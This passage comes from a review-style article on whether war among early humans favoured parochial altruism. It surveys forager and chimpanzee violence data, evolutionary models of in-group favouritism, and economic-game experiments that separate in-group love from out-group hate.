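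Bowles also thought the sample understated ancient warfare. It left out settled foragers, who lived along rich coasts and rivers and in some places fought a great deal. It also came from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when states were suppressing violence and the climate was much more stable than in the Pleistocene. And it missed at least one case, in which a tribe in the Andaman Islands killed four members of other tribes between 1872 and 1902.

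Fry and Söderberg also objected, fairly, that some of the war deaths in Bowles's data were killings of foragers by ranchers and settlers. Bowles replied that this affected two of his 23 estimates, and that removing them lowered the overall average only from 14% to 13%.

Glowacki (2024) made a more damaging criticism of Fry and Söderberg in *The controversial origins of war and peace*. Glowacki went back to the descriptions they had used and found accounts of war that added nothing to their count because the writers gave no number of dead. The sample records only one lethal event for the Yukaghir of Siberia, a case of cannibalism during starvation, but the source also describes raids on neighbouring peoples, captured girls and villages that posted guards. Glowacki also points out that many of the societies lived among farmers or under state rule, and that nobody can calculate a death rate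 from the counts because they come without population sizes or time periods.

In 85% of the lethal events in their data, killer and victim belonged to the same society, so no more than half of the 50 intergroup cases can have been between different societies. But Bowles's F_ST for Arnhem Land compares seven Aboriginal groups, with the Tiwi as one of them, so it does not measure differences between the Tiwi groups that killed each other. If those differences were as small as those between !Kung bands, the limit for the Tiwi, leaving out the altruist's own return, would drop from 0.033 to about 0.006.

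Motives also matter for L, although Bowles argues that they are irrelevant to evolution as long as members of one group cooperated in killing a member of another. The killing has to help the killers' group as a whole. Two brothers who avenge a third may leave their band no better placed to win land, and their victim's band no more likely to disappear.

### Myths on both sides

Researchers on the "deep roots" side think war is very old, perhaps older than our species. Those on the "shallow roots" side think it arose only with settled life, agriculture and hierarchy. Glowacki argues that both sides have overstated their case.

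Shallow-roots researchers often point out that clear evidence of war goes back only about 14,000 years, but there are hardly any skeletons from most of the time before that. African sites from the last 200,000 years have mostly yielded teeth and fragments, with few intact skeletons older than 15,000 years. The skeleton of a raid victim also looks much like that of a murder victim. The oldest well-documented violence, at Sima de los Huesos in Spain, dates from around 430,000 years ago, according to *Bioengineering approaches to dynamic impact analysis for cranial fracture interpretation in arcaheology*, but skull wounds cannot show whether the attacker came from another group.

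Low population density did not prevent war either. Surveys cited by Glowacki found at least occasional war in about 90% of forager societies. In the Nile Valley, violent injuries became less common as the population grew.

Deep-roots researchers have sometimes described forager life as constant war, but that description is no better supported. People in southern Africa exchanged eggshell beads over more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning about 50,000 years ago. Andaman Islanders raided each other at dawn, but they also held ceremonies in which former enemies wept together, exchanged weapons and camped side by side for several days.

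Glowacki concludes that foragers before agriculture probably had both war and cooperation between groups, and that even rare killing could have shaped human evolution. Under the formula for c*, rare war still favours altruism, but the peacetime cost it can sustain falls in proportion to how often war occurs.

Rare war could also have favoured fighting for personal gain rather than altruism. Glowacki describes forager raids as mostly small ambushes with little risk to the attackers, who often gained status and sometimes captured women. Joining a raid on those terms is not a sacrifice, and natural selection might favour it even if it did nothing for the group.

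### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees are a good test, because they also form coalitions to kill members of other groups. In *Violent Cousins*, Wilson and Glowacki (2017) report that 62 of 99 killings at long-term study sites were between communities. The attackers outnumbered the victim by a median of eight to one. Such killings accounted for 3.8% of deaths in one community at Mahale in Tanzania, and for 9.3% and 13% in two at Gombe. The 13% figure is based on only 15 deaths.

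The winners can gain land. The Ngogo chimpanzee community in Uganda killed thirteen outsiders in ten years and expanded its territory by 22%. At Gombe, chimpanzees were heavier and females gave birth more often when their community had a larger territory.

According to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022), much of this violence depends on cooperation. Chimpanzees patrol their borders together and in silence. When researchers played the call of a strange male through a loudspeaker, only parties with at least three adult males approached it. A larger territory benefits even community members who stayed away from the fight, so each chimpanzee has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Lemoine and colleagues think strong social ties between members help overcome this problem.

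They call the behaviour "parochial cooperation" instead of parochial altruism. Nobody has shown that animals other than humans sacrifice themselves in these conflicts, and chimpanzees that fight probably do so because they benefit.

This is awkward for the genetic explanation of human altruism. In 2006 Bowles cited an F_ST of 0.102 for eastern chimpanzees, the subspecies at Gombe. With that figure, the 9.3% death rate and L = 2, the formula gives a maximum cost, c*, of about 0.085 without the altruist's own return, compared with 0.069 for the Murngin. By this measure, war could sustain altruism at least as costly among chimpanzees as among the Murngin, yet chimpanzees show no sign of it. One possible reason is that 0.102 is too high for neighbouring communities, since young females usually move between them. Another is that c* is only the highest cost that selection could tolerate. It does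 not show that a suitable mutation arose or that fighting involved sacrifice.

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and researchers have not reported any killings between their groups. Members of different groups sometimes groom each other and share food. But Glowacki reports that 35% of encounters between groups at one site involved physical aggression, and that at another site, groups joined forces to attack others in 47% of encounters.

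Evidence from chimpanzees and bonobos can't settle what their common ancestor with humans was like, because it lived six to nine million years ago and may have resembled none of the three. Killings between chimpanzee groups are also far less common in the west of Africa than in the east. Explanations for the difference between chimpanzees and bonobos include stronger alliances among female bonobos and less competition for food, both of which would reduce what males can gain by killing neighbours.

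### Genes or learning?

According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic version of parochial altruism implausible, and the estimates above show one difficulty with it. War can spread a costly altruistic gene only if the groups that fight differ genetically, but neighbouring bands can be almost identical.

Bowles modelled genes because they were the harder case. He wrote that the model applies "with even greater force" to learned behaviour, because groups differ more in their customs than in their genes. A person who marries into another band brings their genes but may adopt its rules about sharing and revenge. Migration can therefore make groups more alike genetically while leaving their customs distinct.

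Suppose, for illustration, that a learned rule of sharing had an F_ST of 0.2 between neighbouring groups. At the Anbara's low death rate, the limit on the altruist's sacrifice, leaving out the altruist's own return, would rise from 0.015 to 0.09. A fairly peaceful people could then sustain a sacrifice that would otherwise require more war than the Murngin had.

Customs can also reduce what altruists lose by helping others. Bowles showed in 2006 how sharing food beyond the family does this, since the rest of the group makes up part of an altruist's loss. If foragers pooled two-thirds of their food, which he took as a plausible share, an altruist would bear only a third of the original loss, and in a large group the limit would triple. Monogamy has a similar effect because it reduces differences in how many children people have. Chimpanzees lack these customs, which may help explain why a similar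 level of violence has not made them altruists. Learned behaviour may therefore have made it possible for altruism to spread, even if altruism is partly genetic.

When people learn a trait, c can mean that others are less likely to copy the altruist, rather than that the altruist loses children. This can work against altruism, because people who imitate their richest neighbours may soon learn to be selfish. Groups can prevent this by rewarding generous members or punishing selfish ones, so that altruists are no longer worse off than their neighbours.

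Learning does not rule out inherited tendencies. Glowacki thinks that a long history of war would probably have favoured a readiness to form coalitions and to treat insiders and outsiders differently. Lemoine and colleagues take children's early preference for their own group as a sign of a biological basis. People could inherit such a readiness and still learn who counts as an outsider and whether to raid or trade with them. An inherited hostility toward every other group would fit less well with the Andaman Islanders, who could turn enemies into guests within a few days.

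Learned altruism can also spread without anyone dying. A defeated group can join the winners and adopt their customs, or a group that has never fought can copy a neighbour that is doing well. Deaths in war then don't determine how quickly one group's customs replace another's.

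## Can favouritism toward one's own group evolve without war?

Favouritism evolves without war in several models, and the agents in them need no ill will toward outsiders. Their help only has to go mostly to relatives, or to people who are likely to return it. Hostility is harder to explain, and every model that produces it lets one group gain mates, land or descendants by defeating another.

### Neighbours of the same colour

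The best-known model without war comes from *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by the political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod. Agents live on a square grid and interact only with their four neighbours. Each agent has one of four visible colours, which have no other effect. Two inherited traits determine whether it helps neighbours of its own colour and whether it helps neighbours of other colours, which gives four possible strategies.

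In each round, every agent starts with a 12% chance of having a child. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3. A child occupies an empty site next to its parent and inherits the parent's colour and strategy unless a mutation occurs. Then a tenth of the agents die. The table gives the average shares after 2,000 rounds.

| Strategy | Helps own colour | Helps other colours | Share of agents |
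|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No | 75% |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Selfish | No | No | 8% |
| Traitorous | No | Yes | 2% |

Doubling or halving the main settings changed these shares very little.

Cooperation survives because children stay close to their parents, so a helpful agent soon has helpful children around it. An agent that exchanges help with all four of its neighbours has a 20% chance of reproducing, compared with 12% for an agent in a block of selfish agents. A selfish agent among four helpers has a 24% chance, but its children are also selfish, and they replace the helpers that gave it this advantage.

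Colour matters where two blocks meet. Suppose an ethnocentric agent and a humanitarian agent of different colours stand side by side, each with three helpful neighbours of its own colour. The ethnocentric agent accepts the humanitarian's help and gives none back, so it has a 21% chance of reproducing, compared with 17% for the humanitarian. Over many rounds, the ethnocentric block takes over the humanitarian one.

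Jansson (2013), in *Pitfalls in Spatial Modelling of Ethnocentrism*, argues that the model does little to explain ethnocentrism, because most of an agent's neighbours are copies of itself, so helping them is kin selection whatever their colour. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* supports this criticism, since more cooperation evolved when that study removed the groups from the model. This may be because neighbouring ethnocentric agents of different colours refuse to help each other, which leaves each with an 18% chance of reproducing when it could have had 20%. Colours therefore only determine who is left out of the cooperation in this model and don't create it.

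The model also can't show whether hostility would evolve, because its agents can withhold help from outsiders but can't harm anyone.

### A good name among insiders

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi explained favouritism by what people expect to get from their group, in a theory he called bounded generalized reciprocity. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* sets out its three main ideas. People have evolved to trust that other insiders will cooperate, even ones they don't know. They want insiders to see them as cooperative, because a good reputation brings advantages. And they expect help in return from the group, though not necessarily from the person they helped.

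This can lead people to be generous even when nobody will return the favour. For most of human history, people would probably meet members of their own group again. Snubbing someone they would meet again did them more harm than being kind to someone who then disappeared, so selection would have favoured erring towards kindness. Outsiders give no such cue, and people look after their own interests when dealing with them. The theory therefore predicts less favouritism when insiders can't find out who was generous. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* describes an experiment by Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune that matched this prediction, in which givers stopped favouring insiders when recipients did not know which group the giver belonged to.

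Favouritism is still hard to explain through reputation, because people who help only insiders end up worse off than if everyone helped everyone, and a person who favours insiders usually does worse than one who helps nobody. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012) presents a mathematical model in which people share their opinions of others only within their own group. In this model, favouritism can last even if everyone judges insiders and outsiders by the same standard.

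Suppose one group wrongly believes that a man from another group is mean. A member of the first group refuses to help him, and her own group approves. The man's group knows him as a decent person, so it sees her refusal as mean and stops helping her. Each group now thinks badly of someone in the other, and each further refusal makes these opinions worse. Mistakes do less damage within a group, because its members all hold the same opinion of each person. Two groups can therefore stop helping each other even though nobody disliked outsiders at first.

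In *Parochial altruism: does it explain modern human group psychology?*, Yamagishi and Mifune (2016) criticised the rival theory directly. They argued that costly help for insiders and costly aggression against outsiders, with no expectation of a return, could evolve only through group selection. If it did, three things should be true:

- People should help insiders unconditionally.
- They should attack outsiders at a cost to themselves, even when they gain nothing by it and have nothing to avenge.
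- Those who help insiders most should also be the most aggressive.

They found no support in laboratory experiments for unconditional help. This counts against the simplest form of the Choi and Bowles model, in which altruists contribute regardless of what others do. Group selection in general could still be right, because competition between groups could also spread a habit of helping only those who help back. The third prediction is an imperfect test of the Choi and Bowles model, since the most generous people in it need not be the most hostile.

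### Fighting for mates and land

Other models keep war but explain it differently. *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Lehmann and Feldman, 2008) drops peacetime generosity and gives men two inherited traits. Belligerence raises the chance that a man's group will attack another. Bravery raises the chance that his group wins, whether attacking or defending. Both traits reduce the number of offspring he has.

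When a group is conquered, some of the winners' children grow up on its land in place of the losers' children. If the winners kill nobody, their children take half the places, and if they kill half of the losers, their children take two-thirds. The winning men may gain mates, the winning women may gain land to raise children on, or both may happen. Bravery can spread even if only the women gain, because the women in a brave man's group tend to be his relatives.

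For large groups, bravery spreads when

C / D < 4x(1 − m)[1 + y(1 − m)²] / (N[1 − (1 − m)²(1 − y)]), with y = 2aux(1 − x).

C is the share of his offspring that a brave man loses in a battle, and D is how much more often his group would win if all its men were brave. N is the number of men in the group, m the share of people who migrate, a the chance that a group attacks, u the chance that an attack succeeds, and x the average share of places in a conquered group that the winners take. For belligerence, 2u replaces the 4, and D is how much more often an entirely belligerent group would attack.

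With groups of 50 men and 50 women, 10% migration, a = 0.2, u = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.16 for bravery and 0.04 for belligerence. If a group of brave men won 20 percentage points more often, bravery could spread even if each battle reduced a brave man's number of offspring by about 3%. At 25% migration, the rate that Choi and Bowles used, this limit falls to about 1.3%. Selection favours bravery more strongly than belligerence because bravery helps in defence as well as attack, whereas starting a war benefits the group only if it wins. On these assumptions, war would have made men more willing to defend their group than to start a fight.

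Lehmann and Feldman disagree with Choi and Bowles, who gave kinship little importance in explaining why such traits spread. When Lehmann and Feldman set the relatedness between group members to zero, selection for belligerence fell sharply, even in large groups. Since group selection and kin selection are usually equivalent, part of this disagreement is about terms. But if people move between groups so often that group members are hardly related, there is little reason to expect inherited bravery, however common war is. Bravery that people learn could still spread, in groups of any size.

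The limits may also be too generous. In the model, fathers' genes determine how brave their sons are, and a father loses less than the son does when the son dies. If sons' own genes determined their bravery, selection for it could be up to half as strong. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to such conflicts of interest over whether to go to war.

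In *Evolution of parochial altruism by multilevel selection* (2011), Julián García and Jeroen van den Bergh used simulations to confirm and extend Choi and Bowles's finding that groups of hostile altruists can outcompete more selfish and peaceful ones.

### Repeated dealings and competition between groups

Efferson and colleagues tested whether repeated interactions or group competition alone could produce cooperation, and found that neither did so reliably. They simulated populations of 40 groups of 24 people. Pairs played the same game as the Ngenika and Perepka, with every transfer doubled. Each strategy consisted of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. "Escalators" gave back more than they received, and "de-escalators" gave back less. "Ambiguous" players gave back more when they received little and less when they received a lot.

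Escalators did well at first, but cooperation always collapsed once ambiguous strategies were possible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each player has 1 unit per round, and two escalators end up passing on everything, so each earns 2. One kind of escalator answers a transfer of t with 0.6 + 0.4t, and another with 0.2 + 0.8t. As long as everyone passes on everything, the two kinds behave identically, so chance alone determines which becomes common.

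An ambiguous player, who gives 0.3 + 0.4t after receiving t, earns about 2.07 per round against the first kind of escalator. This is more than the escalators earn from each other, so ambiguous players spread. Against the second kind, an ambiguous player earns only about 1.7. Once ambiguous players are common, they earn 1.5 from each other, while a de-escalator who returns half of what it receives earns about 1.56 from them. De-escalators then take over, stop giving anything, and earn 1 each. In the simulations, increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

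Competition between groups failed for other reasons. Cooperation evolved only when three conditions held together:

- Only 8 of the 24 people in each group migrated per generation, not 16.
- The outcome of a contest depended very strongly on which group was richer.
- People migrated before playing the game. If they migrated afterwards, they took their gains with them, and a cooperative group was no richer when it had to compete.

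Winning can also reduce a group's advantage. A group that defeats its neighbour fills the neighbour's land with its own descendants, so its next rival may be an equally cooperative daughter group. Choi and Bowles avoided this problem by pairing groups at random.

Together, the two processes often led to high cooperation, even when two-thirds of each group migrated and everyone started out selfish. Repeated dealings produced cooperative groups, and competition replaced groups in which cooperation had begun to decay. People evolved to start generously and escalate with insiders, and to start low and de-escalate with outsiders. The Ngenika and Perepka behaved this way, and only the combined model regularly predicted it. This evidence comes from one experiment with two groups who lived about 30 kilometres apart and remembered no fighting between them, so neighbours with a history of war might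 behave differently.

The coldness toward outsiders was partly a by-product of weak selection. Dealings with outsiders had little effect on how many children people had, so chance had a large influence on how they responded to a generous outsider. The worst anyone in the model could do to another was give nothing, so the model can't explain a wish to harm. It doesn't need war either, because "competition" can also mean that two groups want the same scarce resource, or that one group's culture replaces another's.

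### What outsiders have to offer

Outsiders are more useful in real life than in most of these models. Glowacki (2024), in *The evolution of peace*, describes how foragers and other small societies with peaceful neighbours can trade for stone, tools and ritual knowledge they lack. Groups that depend on unreliable rain or game can let each other onto their land in bad years. People can also find partners in other groups, and Glowacki suggests that having relatives there may have made strangers easier to tolerate. War puts these benefits at risk and often leaves a wide strip of good land empty because nobody dares to use it.

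Peace is still difficult because one person can break it. A raider keeps whatever status or loot he wins, while the victim's relatives may take revenge on any member of the raider's group. Glowacki compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating even though everyone would be better off if nobody cheated.

Peace between groups can collapse quickly. During a drought in south-west Ethiopia in 2011, two herding peoples, the Hamar and the Daasanach, began grazing their cattle side by side and visiting each other. They met several times to settle disputes, buried weapons and slaughtered sheep to seal the peace. On 17 September, a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man at a watering hole they shared. The two groups separated their herds, and a week later five young Hamar men killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

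Peace therefore needs rules that each group enforces on its own members. When about 150 young Daasanach once planned an attack, the older men beat them with sticks until they gave it up. After a killing, the offender's group may pay compensation in livestock. It may even hand over one of its men to be killed, as elders of the Erbore, also in Ethiopia, reported doing. Mediators help, but societies without strong leaders often have none. Glowacki concludes that people invented peace, using their ability to make and enforce norms, rather than evolving an innate capacity for it. That ability also lets societies organise larger wars.

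Imada and Mifune, in *Experimental evidence suggests intergroup relations are, by default, neutral rather aggressive*, object that Glowacki's game leaves out the option of doing nothing, and that people in experiments do not attack other groups by default. The experiments are good evidence against a general urge to harm outsiders, but weaker evidence about raiders, because participants in a laboratory cannot steal cattle or win admiration at home.

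Archaeologists can find evidence of trade more easily than of peace. More than 200,000 years ago, people at one site in Kenya got most of their obsidian, a volcanic glass used for tools, from 166 kilometres away, although there was a source 25 kilometres away. Glowacki infers from such finds that groups have cooperated for about 300,000 years. He dates lasting peace to the last 100,000 years, when ornaments and more complex tools suggest that people had group identities and enforceable rules. The dates are uncertain, and trade does not prove peace, since people often keep trading with a group that theirs is fighting. *The roots of peace* (2024) suggests an older basis for peace. Humans may have learned to exchange things within their own groups when tools let them dig up roots and tubers, and later extended the habit to other groups.

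If people favour insiders because they expect something back, as Yamagishi argued, a regular trading partner should receive some of the same treatment. An inherited hostility toward all outsiders would not change so easily. Böhm and colleagues found that the same Americans were slightly more parochial toward some groups than toward others, which fits Yamagishi's account better.

| Model | Why the behaviour spreads | Favours insiders? | Hostile to outsiders? |
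|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and Axelrod | Neighbours are mostly relatives | Yes | No, agents can only withhold help |
| Yamagishi | Insiders return help and reward a good name | Yes | No, outsiders are merely less useful |
| Efferson and colleagues | Repeated dealings combined with group competition | Yes | No, players can only withhold money |
| Lehmann and Feldman | Winners gain mates and land | Only by fighting for them | Yes |
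| Choi and Bowles; García and van den Bergh | Groups of hostile altruists replace others | Yes | Yes |

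## Does helping insiders go with harming outsiders?

Some of the models above produce favouritism and hostility together, and others produce favouritism alone. Experiments can tell the two apart only if people can help their own group without hurting another. When psychologists offer that option, most people take it. A minority still choose harm, and the size of that minority depends heavily on who the outsiders are and whether hurting them also benefits insiders.

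### Groups made from almost nothing

In the 1950s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif had groups of boys at American summer camps compete in contests that only one side could win, and the groups became hostile to each other. Tajfel and Turner (1979) accepted that such conflict is often sufficient to make people discriminate, but argued that it isn't necessary. Their evidence included experiments that Henri Tajfel had published in 1970 and 1971.

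In one of them, 48 schoolboys said which of two painters' pictures they liked better. The experimenters told each boy privately that he belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group", but they had assigned the groups at random. Each boy then sat alone in a cubicle and divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by number and group. He could never give any to himself.

The boys chose from tables of paired payments called matrices. In a typical one with 13 columns, every second column looked like this:

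| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for an insider | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Points for an outsider | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |

The right-hand column gives a boy's own group the most points and also has the largest total, 44, while 13 and 13 is the fair choice. The left-hand column makes sense only for a boy who wants insiders to come out ahead, since it gives the insider 12 points fewer than the right-hand column but puts him 6 points ahead of the outsider. Tajfel and his colleagues found that the boys cared little about the total, and that the wish for a lead had the clearest effect on their choices, even when it meant fewer points for their own group.

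Researchers still score such matrices by how far one aim pulls a person's choices away from another aim. Ramsey's *Group bias and discrimination* lists three of these "pull" scores, each comparing a discriminatory aim with a more generous one.

The boys could only give points, so the matrix can't show whether anyone would have taken points away from an outsider. Accepting fewer points for their own group to get a bigger lead looks like hostility, but an outsider who received 1 point was still better off than before. Some later experimenters asked people to hand out something unpleasant, such as bursts of noise, and found little or no favouritism. However, *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that other researchers have found no such difference between pleasant and unpleasant things.

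The favouritism itself has held up fairly well. Sánchez-Zavala and her colleagues cite a review of four decades of experiments, which found stronger favouritism when people believed they had chosen their group or shared its fate, and weaker favouritism when experimenters stressed equality. Most participants were students in rich countries, but a 2025 study of 20 countries found some favouritism in every one, though its strength varied widely. Researchers have also begun running minimal-group experiments with AI agents.

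### How strong is the favouritism?

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined the results of experiments in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. On average, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium difference. If choices follow a bell curve, a randomly picked choice about an insider would be more generous than one about an outsider 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no favouritism.

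The gap was smaller in games where one person decides how much to give and the other has no say (0.19) than in games where each player's earnings depend on what the other does (0.42). Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew that they belonged to the same group than when only one of them knew. This fits the idea that people favour insiders partly because they expect kindness in return, since a partner who doesn't know you are an insider has no special reason to be kind to you. *Beyond Reciprocity* offers another interpretation, that trusting an insider is more valuable in itself when people know that both sides recognise the bond.

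To find out whether people are rewarding insiders or punishing outsiders, researchers need a neutral partner. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 18,411 people that included such partners. Each participant had 10 units of money, each worth two and a half minutes' average pay in their country. They could keep the units or give some to a partner, who received double the amount given and had the same choice. Everyone made 12 such decisions, each with a different partner. Four partners were from the participant's own country, four were from another country, and four were neutral partners whose nationality the participant didn't know.

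People gave compatriots more than they gave the others in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The gap averaged 0.22 standard deviations and ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. The rule of law, religion and the prevalence of disease did not predict which countries showed more favouritism. Differences between people in the same country were almost ten times as large as differences between countries. The money was hypothetical in most places, but Romano and colleagues paid half the participants in Brazil, India and Poland for real and found the same amount of favouritism.

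For half the decisions, Romano and colleagues told participants that they would publish the choices online under a pseudonym. Participants gave more to everyone when their choices were public, so favouritism did not grow. This counts against the view that people favour insiders mainly to protect their reputation, although people have little reputation to protect under a pseudonym. Participants did expect more generosity from compatriots, and those expectations were associated with favouritism.

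Romano and colleagues concluded that people favoured compatriots rather than penalised foreigners. They acknowledged that their game is poorly suited to studying the wish to harm, because the worst a player can do to another is give nothing.

People also do not treat all outsiders alike. In a study of 25 nations by University of Cologne psychologists, participants shared more with people from countries they saw as similar to their own (*People like to share*, 2026). Hellmann, Berthold and colleagues found signs of the same pattern outside the laboratory (*A letter for Dr. Outgroup*, 2015). They left stamped, addressed letters on car windshields in Bremen, as if a passer-by had found them on the ground, and counted how many arrived. Of 30 letters addressed to a man with a German name, 25 arrived, compared with 24 of 30 for a French name and 20 of 30 for a Turkish name. When the Turkish name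 had "Dr." in front of it, 26 arrived. The numbers are small, and the gap between the German and Turkish names could easily be chance.

### Games that separate love from hate

A soldier who fights helps his own side and hurts the other at the same time, so we can't tell from his willingness to fight which of the two he wants. The intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game devised by the psychologist Gary Bornstein for two teams of three, has the same ambiguity. Each player can keep their money or put it into a pool that benefits their own team and costs the other team money. Someone who contributes may want to help their team or hurt the other, and someone who keeps the money may be selfish or may not want to hurt anyone.

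Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, added a pool that benefits the player's team and leaves the other team alone. A later version replaced the harmful pool with a helpful one that benefits both teams. With simple payoffs, the effects of one token are:

| Choice | The player | Each teammate | Each opponent |
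|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful pool | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless pool | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Helpful pool | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A token costs the player the same and helps teammates equally whichever pool it goes into. If the harmless pool is available, a player who picks the harmful one must either want to hurt the other team or not care about hurting it. If all six players put their ten tokens into the harmful pool, they all earn nothing. They would have earned 20 each by keeping their tokens and 30 each by using the harmless pool.

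In the original game, players put about 30% of their money into the harmful pool. When Halevy and colleagues also offered the harmless pool, the share fell to about 6%, and players contributed more overall. A later experiment gave similar results even after the teams had played several rounds in which harm was the only way to help their own side.

Those teams were random strangers with no reason to dislike each other. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran the games with 395 fans of four German football clubs. Each fan had €40 and played with fellow supporters against fans of the same club, another club or their club's fiercest rival. When they could help their team only by harming the other, 58% contributed. When the harmless pool was also available, 56% contributed to it, 23% contributed to the harmful one and the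 rest kept their money.

The 23% is much higher than the figure for random strangers, but hatred of the rival club probably doesn't explain it. The fans were no more likely to harm a hated rival than to harm another team of their own club's supporters. Some of them may have just wanted to win.

Rivalry mattered when fans chose between helping both teams and helping only their own. Helping the other team as well cost nothing extra, yet 35% of fans refused, and 60% did so when facing their fiercest rival. Many fans were willing to withhold money from a rival team even though they would not take money from it.

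Weisel and Böhm repeated the games with 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. Some of them faced supporters of the NPD, a far-right party that the students saw as morally opposed to their own. Against them, about half of the students who contributed chose the harmful pool over the harmless one. When contributors could help NPD supporters for free, 85% did not. Moral disagreement therefore seems to produce more hostility than ordinary rivalry. Weisel (2015), in *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, found that participants who had been able to help the other side were less inclined to harm it.

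### When victims cannot hit back

In these games, each team can hurt the other. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, suspected that this makes people behave better, because they expect retaliation, so they removed the possibility. Of 144 students in Lausanne, 48 played in teams that could hurt another team which had no way to respond. In each of six rounds, they had 30 units of money to keep or invest:

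- Project A doubled the money and shared it among the investor's team, with the extra paid by the experimenter.
- Project B did the same, but the extra came out of the victims' earnings.
- Project C gave the investor's team nothing and took one unit from the victims for each unit invested.

Projects A and B were equally good for the team, so players could help their team without hurting anyone. On average, players put about 9 units into A, 5 into B and 1 into C, and 30–40% of the money they didn't keep went to projects that hurt the victims. Of the 48 players, 33 put money into B at least once and 18 put money into C.

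Cacault and colleagues then asked the players to explain their choices. Of the 33 who used B, 17 mentioned harming the other group, and 12 of those also wanted to benefit their own. Among those who used A, 13 said they wanted to help their team without harming anyone. Few people paid only to hurt the other group, but far more paid to hurt it when the same investment also helped their team.

Teams that could harm others also contributed about a fifth more in total than teams that had only project A, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was clearest in the last three rounds, because cooperation usually fades near the end of such games and it faded less in the teams that could harm others. Cacault and colleagues take this as support for the idea that hostility toward outsiders helps sustain cooperation among insiders.

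Fear of retaliation does not fully explain the difference from Halevy's result. In a game played once, both teams choose at the same time, so holding back cannot prevent an attack. The six rounds with feedback may also have encouraged people to experiment, and a few said they were only testing the options.

Another experiment suggests that fear makes people attack. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) sorted 176 Japanese students into Klee and Kandinsky groups and paired each with someone from their own group or the other one. Each player had 1,000 yen and could press a button within 30 seconds. The first to press paid 100 yen to make the other player lose 500 yen and to disable their button. A player could attack out of spite, or to avoid being attacked first.

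The attack rate was 19.3% against both insiders and outsiders. In an earlier experiment with higher stakes, the rates were 29% and 32%, which is not a reliable difference either. About half of the players in that experiment attacked when both had a button, but only one of 26 did when the partner had none. Like project C, an attack costs the attacker and gives nothing to their group, and few people want to pay for that. Fear of being attacked is a much stronger motive, but here it was no greater toward outsiders than toward insiders.

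### Measuring altruism and parochialism separately

Games combine several motives in one choice, which is why Böhm and colleagues measured altruism and parochialism separately. They begin with a formula for how much a person values an outcome:

u = x + a × x_in + g × x_out

Here x is the person's own payoff, x_in is an insider's and x_out is an outsider's. The number a says how much the person cares about an insider compared with themselves, and g says the same about an outsider. Someone with a = 0.5 and g = 0.2 would give up €1 if an insider gained more than €2 or an outsider gained more than €5. For a person who cares about insiders, so that a is above 0, the possible values of g are:

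| Value of g | Attitude to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Higher than a | Prefers them to insiders |
| Equal to a | Values them the same as insiders |
| Between 0 and a | Wishes them well, but less than insiders |
| 0 | Does not care about them |
| Below 0 | Wants them to lose |

Three of these attitudes are parochial in the mild sense, but only the last is out-group hate.

Böhm and colleagues scored the two traits by having people make the same six choices about dividing tokens twice. People divided the tokens once between themselves and an insider (or, in some of the studies, an unknown person), and once between an insider and an outsider. In one of the insider-outsider choices, the insider always gets 85 tokens and the person decides how many the outsider gets, from 15 to 85. Leaving the outsider with 15 does nothing for the insider, so a person who does it reliably is showing spite or a wish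 for the insider to have a bigger lead.

These choices let Böhm and colleagues separate weakly parochial people, who do the best they can for the insider and ignore the outsider, from strongly parochial people, who give up some of the insider's tokens to keep the outsider further behind. Across all five studies, about 94% of the measurements came from people who were either even-handed or weakly parochial. At most 6% could have come from strongly parochial people, whose choices come closest to Tajfel's left-hand column.

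People who were kinder to insiders also tended to be fairer to outsiders, which the term "parochial altruism" does not suggest. The table shows this as a positive correlation between the two scores.

| Participants | Groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 171 German students | Engineering and business faculties | 0.54 |
| 193 German football fans | Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 | 0.46 |
| 425 Americans | Democrats and Republicans | 0.54 |
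| 111 Nyangatom men in Ethiopia | Nyangatom and a hostile neighbouring people | −0.01 |
| 236 Americans | The pairs they saw as most and least in conflict | 0.50 and 0.62 |

The students took the test again two weeks later, and about 80% fell into the same category on each scale, so the scores measure something fairly stable. More parochial students also tended to agree more strongly that some groups should rank above others. Altruism and parochialism correlate only moderately, so they are separable traits. The zero correlation among the Nyangatom is weaker evidence that the traits are independent, because 100 of the 111 men were weakly parochial, so their parochialism scores varied too little to correlate with much.

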